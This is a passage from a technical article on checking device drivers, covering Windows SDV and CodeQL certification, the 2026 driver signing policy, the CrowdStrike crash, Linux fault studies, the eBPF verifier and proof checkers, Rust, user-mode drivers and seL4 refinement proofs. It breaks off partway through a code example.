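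The post *SDV needs a little work* describes three days spent getting SDV to run on a simple driver that compiled normally. SDV failed on one of Microsoft's own header files when a C++ file included it, so the developer converted the code to C. SDV then failed because his project passed a version number to the compiler as quoted text. It reported this as a linking error and gave no useful explanation in its standard logs. Once he had worked around both problems, SDV found no errors in the driver. After such an experience, a developer has little reason to run the tool more often than certification requires.

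Developers also had worries about CodeQL. One pointed out that its licence seemed to forbid even trying it on a commercial driver. Microsoft says the Hardware Lab Kit licence overrides GitHub's terms for drivers that a vendor intends to certify, including during automated builds. Another developer called it a "terrifically bad idea" to run CodeQL separately from the normal build, since people would rarely run it. Microsoft's instructions now include a script that runs the queries after each build in Visual Studio, but the vendor has to set it up, and the analysis adds a few minutes.

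The most specific concern was about annotations in SAL, a Microsoft notation that many driver teams use to record how a function uses its arguments and locks. Microsoft replied that CodeQL already used SAL annotations in its queries about interrupt levels, but did not promise to add the missing support for locking annotations. One developer said his team would keep writing the annotations whether or not any tool checked them, because they helped people read the code and find mistakes.

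### What each kind of pass establishes

SDV and CodeQL examine a driver in different ways, and Microsoft also attached different consequences to their reports.

| | SDV | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Typical subject | The order of calls to the kernel | Mistakes in arithmetic, buffers, types and encryption |
| Meaning of a clean result | No such path exists in the model, or none within the search limit when Corral doesn't complete a proof | No code in the database matched |
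| What certification required | A log showing that the vendor ran the tool | No must-fix violations, and results for the must-run queries |
| Effect of a reported defect | None on certification | Blocks the driver if the query is must-fix |

According to Microsoft's page on the Static Tools Logo Test, the log had only to show that the vendor had run SDV and Code Analysis, and the driver didn't have to pass every rule. So even when SDV was compulsory, Microsoft's signature did not guarantee that a driver obeyed SDV's rules.

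Under the old requirement, a developer could submit a driver even if SDV reported that it returned early with its lock held. Microsoft has since replaced SDV with a shallower analysis that can block a driver. Developers must now correct every must-fix violation, but the unreleased lock isn't likely to be among them.

Whether the SDV or the CodeQL requirement removes more defects depends on how vendors behave. A conscientious vendor would have learned more from SDV, if SDV ran. A vendor doing the minimum to get the signature could ignore SDV's reports but has to act on CodeQL's. SDV was precise enough in Microsoft's tests that it might have supported a small must-fix list of its own. However, even a few false alarms across thousands of vendors would have caused disputes, and each vendor would have needed SDV to work with its build.

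### The 2026 kernel trust policy

Certification matters more now that Windows blocks most third-party kernel drivers that haven't been through it. Windows used to trust many drivers signed under the cross-signed program, which Microsoft introduced in the early 2000s. Outside certificate authorities issued signing certificates to driver companies, which signed their own drivers. Waxman (2026), in *Advancing Windows driver security*, wrote that this gave no assurance about the security or compatibility of the code, and that some companies had their signing keys stolen. Microsoft ended the program in 2021 and the certificates have all expired, but Windows continued to accept many drivers signed with them.

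The April 2026 update removed that trust by default on Windows 11 24H2, 25H2 and 26H1 and on Windows Server 2025. Windows now accepts drivers with a WHCP signature and older drivers on an allow list. Microsoft compiled the list from two years of data on which drivers computers load, so that widely used and reputable drivers would keep working.

Windows first enters an evaluation mode, in which it records drivers that the policy would block but still loads them. It switches to enforcement after a Windows 11 machine has run for 100 hours and restarted three times (twice for a server) without loading such a driver. If it loads one, it resets both counts to zero, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*.

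A PC that runs for eight hours a day reaches 100 hours on the thirteenth day. If its owner uses an old measuring instrument every Friday, and the instrument's driver isn't on the allow list, the count restarts each week and never gets past 56 hours. Microsoft chose compatibility over protection for these machines, so the instrument keeps working, but the PC also continues to accept every other cross-signed driver, including any that an attacker installs.

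Once Windows enforces the policy, an ordinary user can't make an exception for a single driver. The user can turn the whole policy off, but only by disabling Secure Boot in the machine's firmware, deleting the policy files and restarting. Microsoft made this manual so that malware with administrator rights couldn't turn the policy off. Organisations that control their machines' Secure Boot keys can allow their private drivers through a separate signed policy.

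The policy checks a driver's signature, not whether the driver passed any tests. Drivers on the allow list may never have gone through CodeQL. A second way to get a Microsoft signature, called attestation signing, lets a vendor submit a driver without Hardware Lab Kit results. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, these drivers don't support Windows Server, and vendors can't distribute them to the general public through Windows Update. A vendor can still distribute one from its own website. Microsoft's description of the policy doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of signature. If Windows accepts both, a vendor can get a new driver into the kernel without passing the Static Tools Logo Test.

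From March 2027, each driver submitted by either route for Windows 11 25H2, 26H1 and Windows Server 2025 or later will need two additional files, according to Microsoft's *Windows 11 driver signing will require SBOMs and VEX statements starting March 2027*, a notice reposted on the Windows 11 Forum. The software bill of materials (SBOM) lists every component in the driver, including the components' own dependencies. The Vulnerability Exploitability Exchange (VEX) statement records whether any publicly known vulnerability affects the driver. Microsoft will refuse to sign a driver if either file is missing or invalid.

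Microsoft attributes the software bill of materials (SBOM) requirement to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act and calls it "not negotiable", but has postponed it before. Microsoft set no date in its guidance for Windows 11 in 2024, then promised enforcement in the second half of 2026 in its guidance for version 25H2. SBOMs should help Microsoft and its customers find affected drivers when someone discovers a flaw in a shared library, but they give no evidence about mistakes in the vendor's own code.

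### Data that arrives after certification

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's Falcon software includes a kernel driver that had passed Microsoft's certification. The update was a new data file, Channel File 291, which told the driver which patterns of activity to look for but left the driver itself unchanged.

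CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published in August 2024, traced the crash to two numbers that should have been equal. In February 2024 the company had added a new type of detection rule for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The definition of this type had 21 fields, but the code in the driver supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This sketch shows the mistake in simplified form:

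```c
for (i = 0; i < 21; i++) {              /* the definition has 21 fields */
    if (IsWildcard(rule[i])) continue;  /* a wildcard matches anything */
    if (!Matches(rule[i], input[i]))    /* input has only 20 values */
        return NO_MATCH;
}
```

The first rules of this type had a wildcard in the last field, so the driver skipped the comparison and did not read a twenty-first value. CrowdStrike's tests used a wildcard there too. One of the new rules on 19 July had a specific pattern in that field, so the driver read past the end of the list, reached an invalid address and crashed Windows. A separate CrowdStrike program checked each data file before release, but it was also written for a driver that supplied 21 values, so it approved the file. Many of the machines crashed again at every restart, because Windows loaded the driver and the driver read the same file.

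The driver went through certification months before this data existed. Repeating certification for each data file would have been impractical for a company that sends out new rules whenever it learns of new attacks. A static check might also have missed the mistake. Microsoft's July 2025 announcement suggests that antivirus drivers didn't yet have to pass the CodeQL test in 2024. SDV's rules mostly concerned calls to the kernel, and its original engine assumed that a pointer stayed within its object.

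A checker could have found the defect in the driver without the faulty file. It would have needed a rule against reading past the end of a list, and an environment model in which the data file could contain anything, including a detection rule with a specific pattern in its last field. CrowdStrike repaired the driver by adding a test that stops it from reading beyond the values it has, whatever the file contains. The company also began releasing new data files in stages, so that a mistake its checks missed would reach fewer machines.

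## Counting the defects removed

Certification records show which drivers passed a check, but not how many defects the check removed. For SDV, Microsoft published defect counts for its own drivers and for the sample drivers it gives to other companies.

The first bug SLAM found, in the floppy-disk driver, was already known. A Windows manager had supplied the driver as a test at the request of SLAM's developers. Ball and colleagues recounted in 2004 that SLAM then found two previously unknown bugs in sample drivers, and five more with new rules on request handling.

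### Counts that rise and fall

*A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* gives the later counts for sample drivers.

| Windows release | SDV version | Sample drivers | Real bugs found | Explanation in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server 2003 | 1.3 | 30 samples | About one per driver | None, though the samples were already well tested |
| Vista | 1.4 and 1.5 | WDM | About one per two drivers | Microsoft had fixed the earlier bugs, but better rules exposed others and changes to the samples added more |
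| Server 2008 | 1.6 | WDF | One per three drivers | The interface was simpler, and Microsoft developed the samples alongside the rules |
| Windows 7 | 2.0 | WDF | About one new bug per driver | Engineers had improved the WDF rules |
| Windows 7 | 2.0 | WDM | Few | The samples had changed little |

Between Server 2008 and Windows 7, the number of bugs found per WDF sample tripled, mainly because the rules had improved. A higher count can therefore mean better checking rather than worse drivers. The bugs also affected drivers beyond the samples, because developers at other companies often copy sample code into their own.

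The largest published count comes from the development of Windows 7, when Microsoft required its own drivers and the sample drivers to go through SDV. SDV found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers, or about two per driver, and Microsoft fixed all those in its own drivers. Microsoft ran SDV after all its other tools, so these bugs were in addition to any the other tools had found. Two simpler Microsoft tools, PREfix and PREfast, found more than 12% of all the bugs that Microsoft fixed before it released Windows Server 2003. They ran on the entire Windows source code, whereas SDV checked only drivers, so the two results don't show which method is better.

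SDV's developers admitted that they had no reliable data on bugs in other companies' drivers, which cause most blue screens. The best evidence is an anecdote from the 2003 conference where outside developers tried SDV on their own code. Ball and colleagues reported that almost all of them found at least one bug, but gave no count.

The trial on 126 WDM drivers produced 206 defect reports. When Ball and colleagues published their results in 2006, they had investigated 65 of these with the drivers' owners and found that 53 were real. If the same proportion held for the rest, the drivers contained about 168 real defects, or 1.3 each. That estimate is rough because the paper doesn't explain how the team chose the 65 reports. All the drivers had been in use for years, and Windows kernel experts had reviewed their code.

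### A bug that testing missed

One of those defects was in the parallel-port driver of Windows XP, which has 24,536 lines. A programmer introduced it while adding support for plug and play. It survived code reviews and extensive testing until SDV checked the rule against completing a request twice. This is a simplified version of the function:

```c
NTSTATUS ClosePort(DEVICE *dev, IRP *irp)
{
    if (dev->surpriseRemoved) {       /* user has unplugged the port */
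        CompleteRequest(irp);         /* first completion */
        goto exit;
    }
    /* ... ordinary steps for closing the port ... */
exit:
    return CompleteAndReleaseLock(irp, dev);   /* completes irp again */
}
```

If a user pulls a laptop out of its docking station while Windows is closing the port, the function enters the first branch and completes the request. It then jumps to the exit, where a helper function completes the same request again.

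A tester would have to remove the laptop at the right moment to trigger the bug. SDV's harness can start the function with the driver's data in any state, including one where the port has just disappeared. The checker must also follow the request's address through several functions to confirm that both completions apply to the same request.

Other defects were further from their causes. Ball and colleagues listed 23 real defects in 26 sample drivers. The shortest error path had 29 steps, and the longest had 344 steps across 47 functions of the driver and the environment model. More than half the paths had at least 123 steps.

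### What the checkers find

The defects SDV finds are mostly violations of the rules for how a driver and the kernel interact. Checkers for Linux have found many of the same kinds of defects, as well as memory errors, which SDV's rules didn't cover.

| Kind of defect | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Request handling | A driver completes a request but tells the kernel that it is still pending | The kernel and the driver disagree about who controls the request |
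| Interrupt level | A driver raises the level and much later calls a function that uses memory Windows may have moved to disk | Crash |
| Locking | A driver completes a request while it holds a spin lock | Deadlock, in which threads wait for each other forever |
| Null pointers | A driver uses newly allocated memory without testing whether the allocation succeeded | Crash when memory runs short |
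| Resource leaks | A driver exits without releasing something it acquired | The resource stays unavailable |

SDV's bug counts leave out wrong device behaviour, requests that never finish, and most data races (threads changing shared data without coordination), because its rules and sequential analysis didn't cover them. The counts also leave out most design faults, although writing the rules exposed some. Engineers writing rules for Microsoft's driver framework found and corrected inconsistencies in how it handled completing and cancelling requests. Those corrections may have prevented mistakes in many later drivers, but SDV's bug totals don't include them.

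### Linux drivers, ten years apart

Linux's source code is public, so researchers can apply the same checks to many years of it. In *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (2001), Chou, Yang and colleagues ran twelve checkers on 21 versions of Linux spanning seven years and found 1,025 bugs. They inspected more than half by hand and assumed the rest were real, because the checkers that reported them raised few false alarms. Two-thirds of the bugs came from using a pointer that might be null, or from calling a function that may have to wait when a spin lock is held or interrupts are disabled.

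Drivers made up over 70% of the code in the latest version, so they would have had most of the bugs even if they were no worse than the rest. To correct for this, the researchers divided the number of errors of each kind by the number of places where a programmer could have made that error. For unchecked null pointers, for example, they counted every call to a function that can return one. By this measure, the error rate for locks was almost seven times higher in drivers than in the rest of the kernel, and the rate for several other kinds of error was almost three times higher.

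Chou and colleagues suggested two reasons: driver writers often know the device better than the operating system, and drivers get less testing than the central parts of the kernel because few people own any particular device.

The researchers also warned that their measure can make good code look bad. Suppose one component requests memory twice and forgets to check one result, while another requests it 100 times and forgets to check ten. The first has an error rate of 50% and the second only 10%, although the first has one bug and the second has ten. The sevenfold difference is also based on few cases, because the study found only 26 lock errors in the whole kernel.

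*Faults in Linux* (Palix, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) repeated the experiment ten years later, and *Faults in Linux 2.6* (Palix, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) extended it to Linux 3.0. The original checkers weren't public, so the team wrote its own from the published descriptions. They first ran these on Linux 2.4.1, the last version in the earlier study, and found 569 faults. The fault rate for locks was again much higher in drivers, by a factor of more than eight, but this time the comparison involved only five faults.

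The team then checked every main release from Linux 2.6.0 in December 2003 to Linux 3.0 in July 2011. The same fault often produced a report in many versions, so they matched 51,449 reports to 5,169 distinct cases. They judged 3,146 of these to be real faults.

Over those years the code grew by 160%, but the number of faults present grew by only 12.5%, so faults per line fell by 57%. Developers were adding faults at a higher rate than before, but the rate at which they removed them had risen more.

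Drivers still contained the most faults, but from Linux 2.6.19 onwards their fault rate was about average for the kernel. Code written for particular processors had the highest rate for most of the period. Immature drivers in a separate "staging" directory, which standard Linux distributions leave out, later had a higher rate.

Palix and colleagues suggested that the 2001 study had helped by directing attention to drivers. They were less confident about checking tools, which they thought had made only a small difference to these kinds of fault. Releases with more patches that credited a tool tended to have more faults removed (a correlation of 0.64), but this could be because some releases received more patches of every kind. Their study had no group of similar drivers that developers left unchecked, so it can't separate the effect of tools from those of reviews, testing and a growing number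 of contributors.

A checker has to keep running because new code brings new faults. In Linux 2.6.16, the kernel's developers introduced new functions for taking and releasing a kind of lock. In the next release, 23 of the 25 new lock faults involved those functions. The new btrfs file system brought 31 null-pointer faults in Linux 2.6.29. Half of all faults disappeared within just over a year, but removing 80% took about three years.

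### Fixes from Linux Driver Verification

The Russian Linux Driver Verification programme measures its results partly by the fixes it contributes to the kernel. Its engineers check drivers against formal rules, confirm the defects and send patches to the maintainers, the developers who decide what enters Linux. The list of fixes for CPAchecker, one of the programme's model checkers, includes two dated 2 October 2021 that remove null-pointer errors from the w83793 and w83792d drivers, which monitor hardware conditions such as temperature.

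An accepted fix is better evidence than a report from a tool, because the maintainer has agreed that the code should change. But the number of fixes depends on how people count them. The two 2021 patches have nearly identical titles and concern similar drivers, so they may correct one copied mistake or two separate ones. The number also depends on how much time the engineers spend on reporting. The Linux Verification Center's *Our Contribution* calls the problems it has reported a side effect of its main work, developing verification technology. The total could therefore be low because the centre was working on its tools, even if the drivers had many defects.

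### From defects to crashes

Removing a defect prevents a crash only if someone would have triggered the defect. Suppose a driver has one defect that crashes a machine once in 1,000 hours of use and another that does so once in ten million hours. Fixing either counts as one defect removed, but fixing the first prevents 10,000 times as many crashes.

Palix and colleagues classified kinds of fault by whether they were likely to cause a crash or hang in normal use or only in exceptional conditions, such as a shortage of memory. Of the 569 faults counted in Linux 2.4.1, 524 (about 92%) were of the second kind, which most users would rarely or never encounter. Developers seem to deal with the others first, since those kinds had the shortest lives, in some cases about a year.

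Rare faults can still cause harm. An attacker can create the exceptional condition that triggers one, and at least one null-pointer fault in Linux let an attacker take full control of a machine. Checkers are most useful for these rare faults, because ordinary use and testing will eventually expose many of the frequent crashes anyway.

A fuzzer, by contrast, runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and records the failures. Google's syzbot continuously tests Linux with generated sequences of requests to the kernel and reports the crashes to developers. Each report comes from an actual failure, so developers don't have to check whether the path is possible. But a fuzzer finds bugs only in code it runs, and many drivers do little without their device or a simulation of it. To find the parallel-port bug, a fuzzer would have to simulate removing the port during a close request. A static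 checker needs no device, and about two-thirds of the bugs that KNighter's checkers found were in driver code. Counts from fuzzers and checkers aren't directly comparable, since one defect can cause several different crashes and many defects never cause any.

Crash statistics would be a better measure of the benefit to users, but they are easy to misread. In 2006 Ball and colleagues cited an estimate that driver bugs caused 85% of crashes in Windows XP. Microsoft's later analysis, which left out its own drivers, put the figure at 70% of blue screens. The lower figure doesn't show that drivers improved, because their share also falls when other crashes increase. For example, if drivers keep causing 85 crashes while other crashes rise from 15 to 36, the drivers' share falls from 85% to about 70%.

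A fair test would compare crashes per hour of use with and without the check. Neither the 2006 paper nor the SLAM article reports such a comparison, although Microsoft already collected crash reports that identified the driver responsible. Comparing vendors that used SDV with vendors that didn't would be misleading, because careful vendors were probably more likely both to use SDV and to test more. Microsoft could instead have released an update that corrected only the defects SDV had found in a driver, and compared that driver's crash rate on similar machines with and without the update.

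## Restricting code so that it can be checked

Engineers can restrict what programmers write, instead of building a stronger checker, so that a simple check settles more cases. Microsoft did this when it designed a driver interface together with the rules for using it. Linux goes further with eBPF programs, which its kernel analyses before running, and the Rust language turns some kinds of defect into compile-time errors. Microsoft is also moving drivers out of the Windows kernel, which limits the damage a fault can do but does not show that a driver is free of faults.

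### An interface designed alongside its rules

The Windows Driver Framework (WDF) gives driver writers ready-made code for tasks that many drivers share. The SDV team wrote its rules for WDF early enough to influence the interface. If a rule was hard to express naturally in SLIC, WDF's designers tried to reorganise the interface to make it easier to verify, according to *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*.

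Suppose an interface let drivers cancel a request by setting a bit in a shared structure. SLIC handlers run only at function calls and returns, so a rule about cancelled requests could detect the cancellation only by checking the structure at a later call. If the designers replaced the bit with a function, the rule would need only one more handler. Driver writers would lose a shortcut, but the checker would no longer have to track the structure's contents.

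Writing the rules early doesn't fully explain SDV's better results on WDF drivers, because the framework also does work that drivers for the older interface, WDM, had to do themselves. The approach also doesn't help existing drivers unless someone rewrites them. Designers can change an interface easily only before thousands of drivers depend on it.

### How Linux checks an eBPF program

eBPF lets users extend a running Linux kernel with small programs, for example to monitor the system or filter network traffic. The programs run inside the kernel, so Linux first passes each one to a static analyser called the verifier. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, list what it checks: the program must use memory safely, have bounded control flow and terminate on every input. A program has only eleven registers, the processor's slots for single values, and can call only the kernel functions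 that Linux allows for its type of program.

Suppose a program uses `i`, one byte from a network packet, to choose an entry from a table of sixteen 4-byte numbers. The table is in a map, a data store that eBPF programs can use.

```c
u32 *table = bpf_map_lookup_elem(&numbers, &key); /* 64 bytes, or null */
if (table == NULL) return 0;
if (i > 15) return 0;
value = table[i];
```

The verifier simulates the compiled instructions one by one and records each register's type and possible values.

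| Instruction | What the verifier knows afterwards |
|---|---|
| Load `i` into r6 | r6 is a number from 0 to 255 |
| Look up the table | r0 is either the address of a map value or null |
| Leave if r0 is null | r0 is the address of a 64-byte map value |
| Leave if r6 > 15 | r6 is from 0 to 15 |
| Multiply r6 by 4 | r6 is from 0 to 60, and its last two bits are zero |
| Add r6 to r0 | r0 points 0 to 60 bytes into the table |
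| Read 4 bytes at r0 | The read ends at byte 64 at the latest, so it is safe |

The two zero bits show that the read is correctly aligned. If the programmer had written `i > 16`, the offset could reach 64 and the read could end at byte 68, so the verifier would reject the program. It would also reject a version without the null test, because it forbids arithmetic on an address that may be null.

The verifier also enforces a rule much like the one for spin locks. A program that looks up a network socket receives a reference to the socket and must release it before ending. If any path ends without the release, the verifier rejects the program with the message "Unreleased reference" and identifies the instruction that acquired the reference. A program with a mistake equivalent to the driver's, which returned early with a lock held, would therefore never run.

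Following every path separately could take too long, so the verifier skips some of the work, as *eBPF verifier* in the Linux kernel documentation explains. It may have accepted the rest of the program from a given instruction with register r1 between 0 and 15. If another path then reaches that instruction with r1 between 0 and 7 and everything else equal, the verifier doesn't analyse the rest again. It also ignores differences in registers that the remaining code never reads.

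The eBPF verifier checks a fixed maximum number of instructions, counted across all the paths it simulates, so a short program with many branches can exceed the limit. A program that exceeds this limit can't be loaded into the kernel, whereas a Windows driver could still be loaded after SDV timed out on it. Loops are also restricted. The kernel documentation describes a first pass that rejects them altogether, while Cai and colleagues describe the requirement as bounded control flow.

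### Mistakes in the verifier

A mistake in the verifier's analysis can let an unsafe program into the kernel. *Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers* (2021) cites several such mistakes, including CVE-2020-8835, which let attackers raise their privileges.

Much of the difficulty is in tracking which values each register could hold. The verifier keeps four ranges for each register, for signed and unsigned numbers of 32 and 64 bits. It also keeps a tristate number, which marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown, so 01x0 stands for 4 or 6. Each arithmetic instruction needs an operation that updates these records without ruling out any value the register could hold.

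Researchers have proved many of these operations correct. The 2021 paper proved addition and subtraction of tristate numbers correct and contributed a new multiplication algorithm to Linux. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) describes the algorithm that replaced it in Linux 6.18 and includes proofs in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical arguments. The Agni project proved the verifier's arithmetic and branch operations sound in versions up to Linux 7.1-rc1.

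Yet for more than three years the verifier kept producing impossible ranges, whose minimum was larger than their maximum. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, trace the problem with this example:

1. The verifier has recorded a range of 0 to 15 for r1, and its tristate number shows that r1 is exactly 15.
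2. The program tests whether r1 is at most 10. An older version of the verifier looked only at the range, so it concluded that the test could succeed.
3. On the path where the test succeeds, it narrowed the range to 0 to 10.
4. It then combined the range with the tristate number, which raised the minimum to 15 and left a range from 15 to 10.
5. It noticed the contradiction, discarded everything it knew about the register's value and continued along a path that no run can take.

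Agni's proof doesn't rule out this fault because its theorem guarantees only that the verifier keeps every value that can occur when a branch runs, and here no value can occur. The fault doesn't let accepted programs misbehave, but it can make the verifier reject a safe program because of code that never runs. In one incident, after a machine restarted, the kernel rejected valid networking programs from Cilium, which enforces network policies for software containers, and an entire cluster lost its connectivity.

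Vishwanathan and colleagues fix this by testing after each branch whether the records still have a value in common. Suppose the range is 5 to 11 and the tristate number allows only 4 and 12. Their function `tnum_step` jumps from 5 to the next allowed value, 12. Because 12 is above 11, the path is impossible and the verifier can drop it. The test adds 1.48% to the verifier's work on average. The researchers proved `tnum_step` correct, and Linux has adopted it.

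Range analysis is only part of the verifier. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) noted that nobody had comprehensively investigated whether all the verifier's safety guarantees were sound. The verifier's many features and frequent changes make its soundness difficult to prove, even though the programs it checks are small.

### Safe programs that fail the check

The verifier gains speed by tracking each register separately, but this makes it reject some safe programs. Cai and colleagues give an example that writes two records of function calls, called stack traces, into one 800-byte buffer:

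```c
usize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, raw_data, 800, ...);
if (usize < 0) return 0;
ksize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, raw_data + usize, 800 - usize, ...);
```

The first call writes up to 800 bytes and returns the number written. The second starts where the first stopped and may use only the remaining space, so it always ends by byte 800. The verifier finds that the starting point and the length are each between 0 and 800, but it doesn't record that a later start leaves less space. It therefore calculates that the write could end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

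SLAM would respond to such a false alarm by adding a predicate, but an eBPF programmer has to rewrite the code until the verifier accepts it. A compiler can undo that work by rearranging the instructions without changing the program's behavior.

Two projects, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) and Proof-Carrying BPF, let the user supply a proof instead. When the verifier can't confirm that an access is safe, it writes a formula stating that the program reaches the access and the access is unsafe. A solver outside the kernel looks for a proof that the formula can't be true, and a small checker inside the kernel checks each step. The proof for the stack traces shows that the start plus the length equals 800 whatever the value of `usize`. It has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes. These projects' proofs let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs that it had previously rejected.

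Finding a proof takes much more work than checking one, so this arrangement keeps the complicated solver out of the kernel. The kernel's safety then depends on the proof checker. BCF's checker had about 5,000 lines of C, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. The checker could let some steps pass unchecked, and some of its rules for rewriting formulas were mathematically wrong. The researchers forged proofs that made the kernel accept unsafe programs.

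Keel, a replacement for BCF's proof checker, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs, uses memory safely and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. In a test on 1,891 proofs, Keel accepted everything that BCF's checker did, plus 16 valid proofs that BCF's checker rejected. It was also 1.3 times as fast overall, so the stronger guarantee didn't slow the kernel down. But the guarantee assumes that the verifier produces the right formula and that the C compiler translates Keel correctly.

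### Rules built into the language

Rust is a programming language whose compiler keeps track of which part of a program owns each piece of memory. It rejects code that uses memory after freeing it, or that lets two threads change the same data without coordination. A Rust library can also tie a lock to the data it protects. This sketch repeats the driver function from the beginning, with the queue inside its lock:

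```rust
let mut queue = dev.queue.lock();    // the only way to reach the queue
let buf = match allocate(size) {
    Some(b) => b,
    None => return Err(NoMemory),    // the lock is released here
};
queue.push(buf);
Ok(())                               // or here
```

Calling `lock` returns a value called a guard. The compiler inserts code that releases the lock wherever the function ends and the guard goes out of scope, including at the early return, so the programmer can't forget to release it. The programmer also can't reach the queue without taking the lock, a property that SLAM didn't check.

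The compiler doesn't prevent two threads from waiting forever for each other's locks, and it doesn't check that a driver calls the kernel's functions in the right order unless someone designs the library to enforce that order. It also can't fully check calls to kernel functions written in C or accesses to device memory at particular addresses. Drivers need both, and programmers put them in blocks marked `unsafe`. A mistake in one of these blocks can corrupt memory that the rest of the program uses, so reviewers have to examine them as carefully as they would C code.

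Writing eBPF programs in Rust would replace the verifier's restrictions with the compiler's. Cai and colleagues object that the kernel would then have to trust Rust's runtime, the supporting code that Rust programs rely on, which would significantly increase the amount of code that has to be correct. Microsoft (2025) directs developers to a public code repository for writing Windows drivers in Rust.

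### Moving drivers out of the kernel

A user-mode driver, like an ordinary application, can't overwrite the kernel's memory. If it fails to release one of its own locks, its process may hang and the device may stop responding, but the rest of Windows keeps running. This protection works even if nobody finds the defect.

In *Preparing for what's next* (November 2025), Microsoft announced that it expected to significantly reduce kernel-mode code over the coming years in drivers for networking, cameras, USB, printers, batteries, storage and audio. Vendors can move their own code to user mode or rely on a class driver, which Microsoft writes for a whole category of devices. Microsoft had already begun a private trial of a system that lets antivirus products work from user mode, where a mistake like the one in CrowdStrike's driver would crash the antivirus program instead of Windows.

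Microsoft's *Raising the bar together* introduced the Driver Quality Initiative in May 2026. The initiative continues this work and also covers better management of driver updates and measures of quality that include performance and heat as well as crashes. Microsoft's *WinHEC Driver Quality Initiative updates for Windows 11* describes a recovery service, planned for September 2026 as part of the initiative, that would use Windows Update to replace a faulty driver with an earlier version.

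Separate memory alone doesn't protect the kernel from devices that use direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write memory without involving the processor in each transfer. A user-mode driver could give its device a wrong address, and the device could then overwrite the kernel. Microsoft addresses this with DMA remapping, which restricts the memory that a device can reach.

Microsoft will also apply remapping to drivers that stay in the kernel, along with mandatory compiler safeguards and "driver isolation", which is meant to limit how far a fault can spread. The announcement didn't explain how isolation works. In *Microsoft Ignite*, a discussion on OSR's forum, a developer asked how Windows would enforce it and how it would affect driver design.

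Performance is the main technical objection to running drivers in user mode. Windows has supported user-mode drivers for about twenty years, but Wi-Fi drivers stayed in the kernel because they handle a continuous stream of packets, and passing data between user mode and the kernel can slow that stream. Clubic's *Windows 11 : Microsoft veut en finir avec les BSOD* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to move Wi-Fi drivers out of the kernel in 2027, with support for DMA in its user-mode framework. ID.nl's *Windows 11 moet minder vaak crashen door nieuwe wifi-update* reports that Microsoft expects no noticeable loss of speed. Graphics drivers, already exempt from the CodeQL requirement, will stay in the kernel for performance reasons.

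Class drivers support only the functions that all devices of a type share, so a vendor still needs its own driver for a special feature such as the lighting on a game controller, as Mynavi News' *Windows 11のクラッシュを減らす、Microsoftがメーカー製ドライバーへの依存縮小へ* (2026) points out. Vendors have a reason to keep writing these drivers, because special features distinguish their products from competitors'.

Old hardware is harder to deal with. Wi-Fi chip makers have to adapt their drivers, and Microsoft hasn't said which existing cards will benefit. When Microsoft stopped trusting older driver signatures by default, a reader of the OSNews article *Microsoft removes trust for drivers signed with the cross-signed driver program* worried about a film scanner last manufactured in 2005 or 2006. Its maker is unlikely to write a user-mode driver now, so either Windows keeps accepting the old kernel driver, with any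 defects it has, or the owner loses the use of a working scanner.

Microsoft has published little evidence of how much the move helps. Windows Latest's *Microsoft's Windows 11 quality reset now targets bad drivers behind crashes* (2026) reports that Windows was more reliable and secure with class drivers and user-mode drivers in internal tests, but neither the November 2025 announcement nor the May 2026 one gives crash rates. Crash rates alone could overstate the benefit, because a driver that fails every hour in user mode may no longer crash Windows but still interrupts the user's connection each time.

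Replacing many vendors' drivers with one class driver also means that a defect can affect every device of that type. But it makes thorough checking more worthwhile, because Microsoft has the source code and one proof or repair would benefit all those devices. User mode offers protection only if the kernel enforces the boundary correctly, even when a driver misbehaves.

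## Proving a whole kernel or hypervisor correct

seL4 is a small kernel that runs its device drivers in user mode. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported a machine-checked proof of its functional correctness, which means that the C code always behaves as the specification describes. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before for a complete general-purpose kernel.

Functional correctness is a much stronger property than obeying SDV's rules. It would also rule out a disk driver that writes the wrong data, if the specification states which data to write. The proof was feasible partly because seL4 is a microkernel, which handles little more than threads, memory, messages and access rights and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

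### Three descriptions of one kernel

The seL4 team described the kernel at three levels and proved that each lower level does only what the level above it allows, a relationship called refinement. The abstract specification describes what each kernel call does but not how. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. The team wrote this specification as a Haskell prototype, and a tool translated it into the language of Isabelle/HOL, the program that checks the proof. The third level is the C code, which programmers then wrote by hand to make it fast.

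The scheduler, which chooses the next thread to run, shows how the levels differ. Suppose threads A and B have priority 5 and A is first in the queue. Thread C has priority 2, and thread D can't run because it is waiting for a message. An idle thread runs when no other thread can.

| Level | How it chooses | Possible choices here |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Any thread that can run, or the idle thread | A, B, C or idle |
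| Executable specification | The first thread that can run, starting from the highest-priority queue | A |
| C code | The same search through linked lists in memory | A |

The executable specification refines the abstract one because A is among the permitted choices. If it could choose D, the proof would fail.

A scheduler that always chose the idle thread would satisfy seL4's abstract specification, even though no program would ever run. The executable specification, which the C code must also match, rules this out.

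To prove refinement, the team defined a relation R that states when a state s of the C program represents a state σ of the specification. For example, each linked list in memory must hold the same threads, in the same order, as the matching queue in the specification. The team then proved this for every kernel operation:

If R(s, σ) holds and the C code can move from s to s′, then the specification can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

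If the two start in matching states, they still match after one step, and so after any number of steps. This simplified function, which changes a thread's priority, shows what the proof can catch:

```c
void SetPriority(Thread *t, int new)
{
    if (t->queued) {
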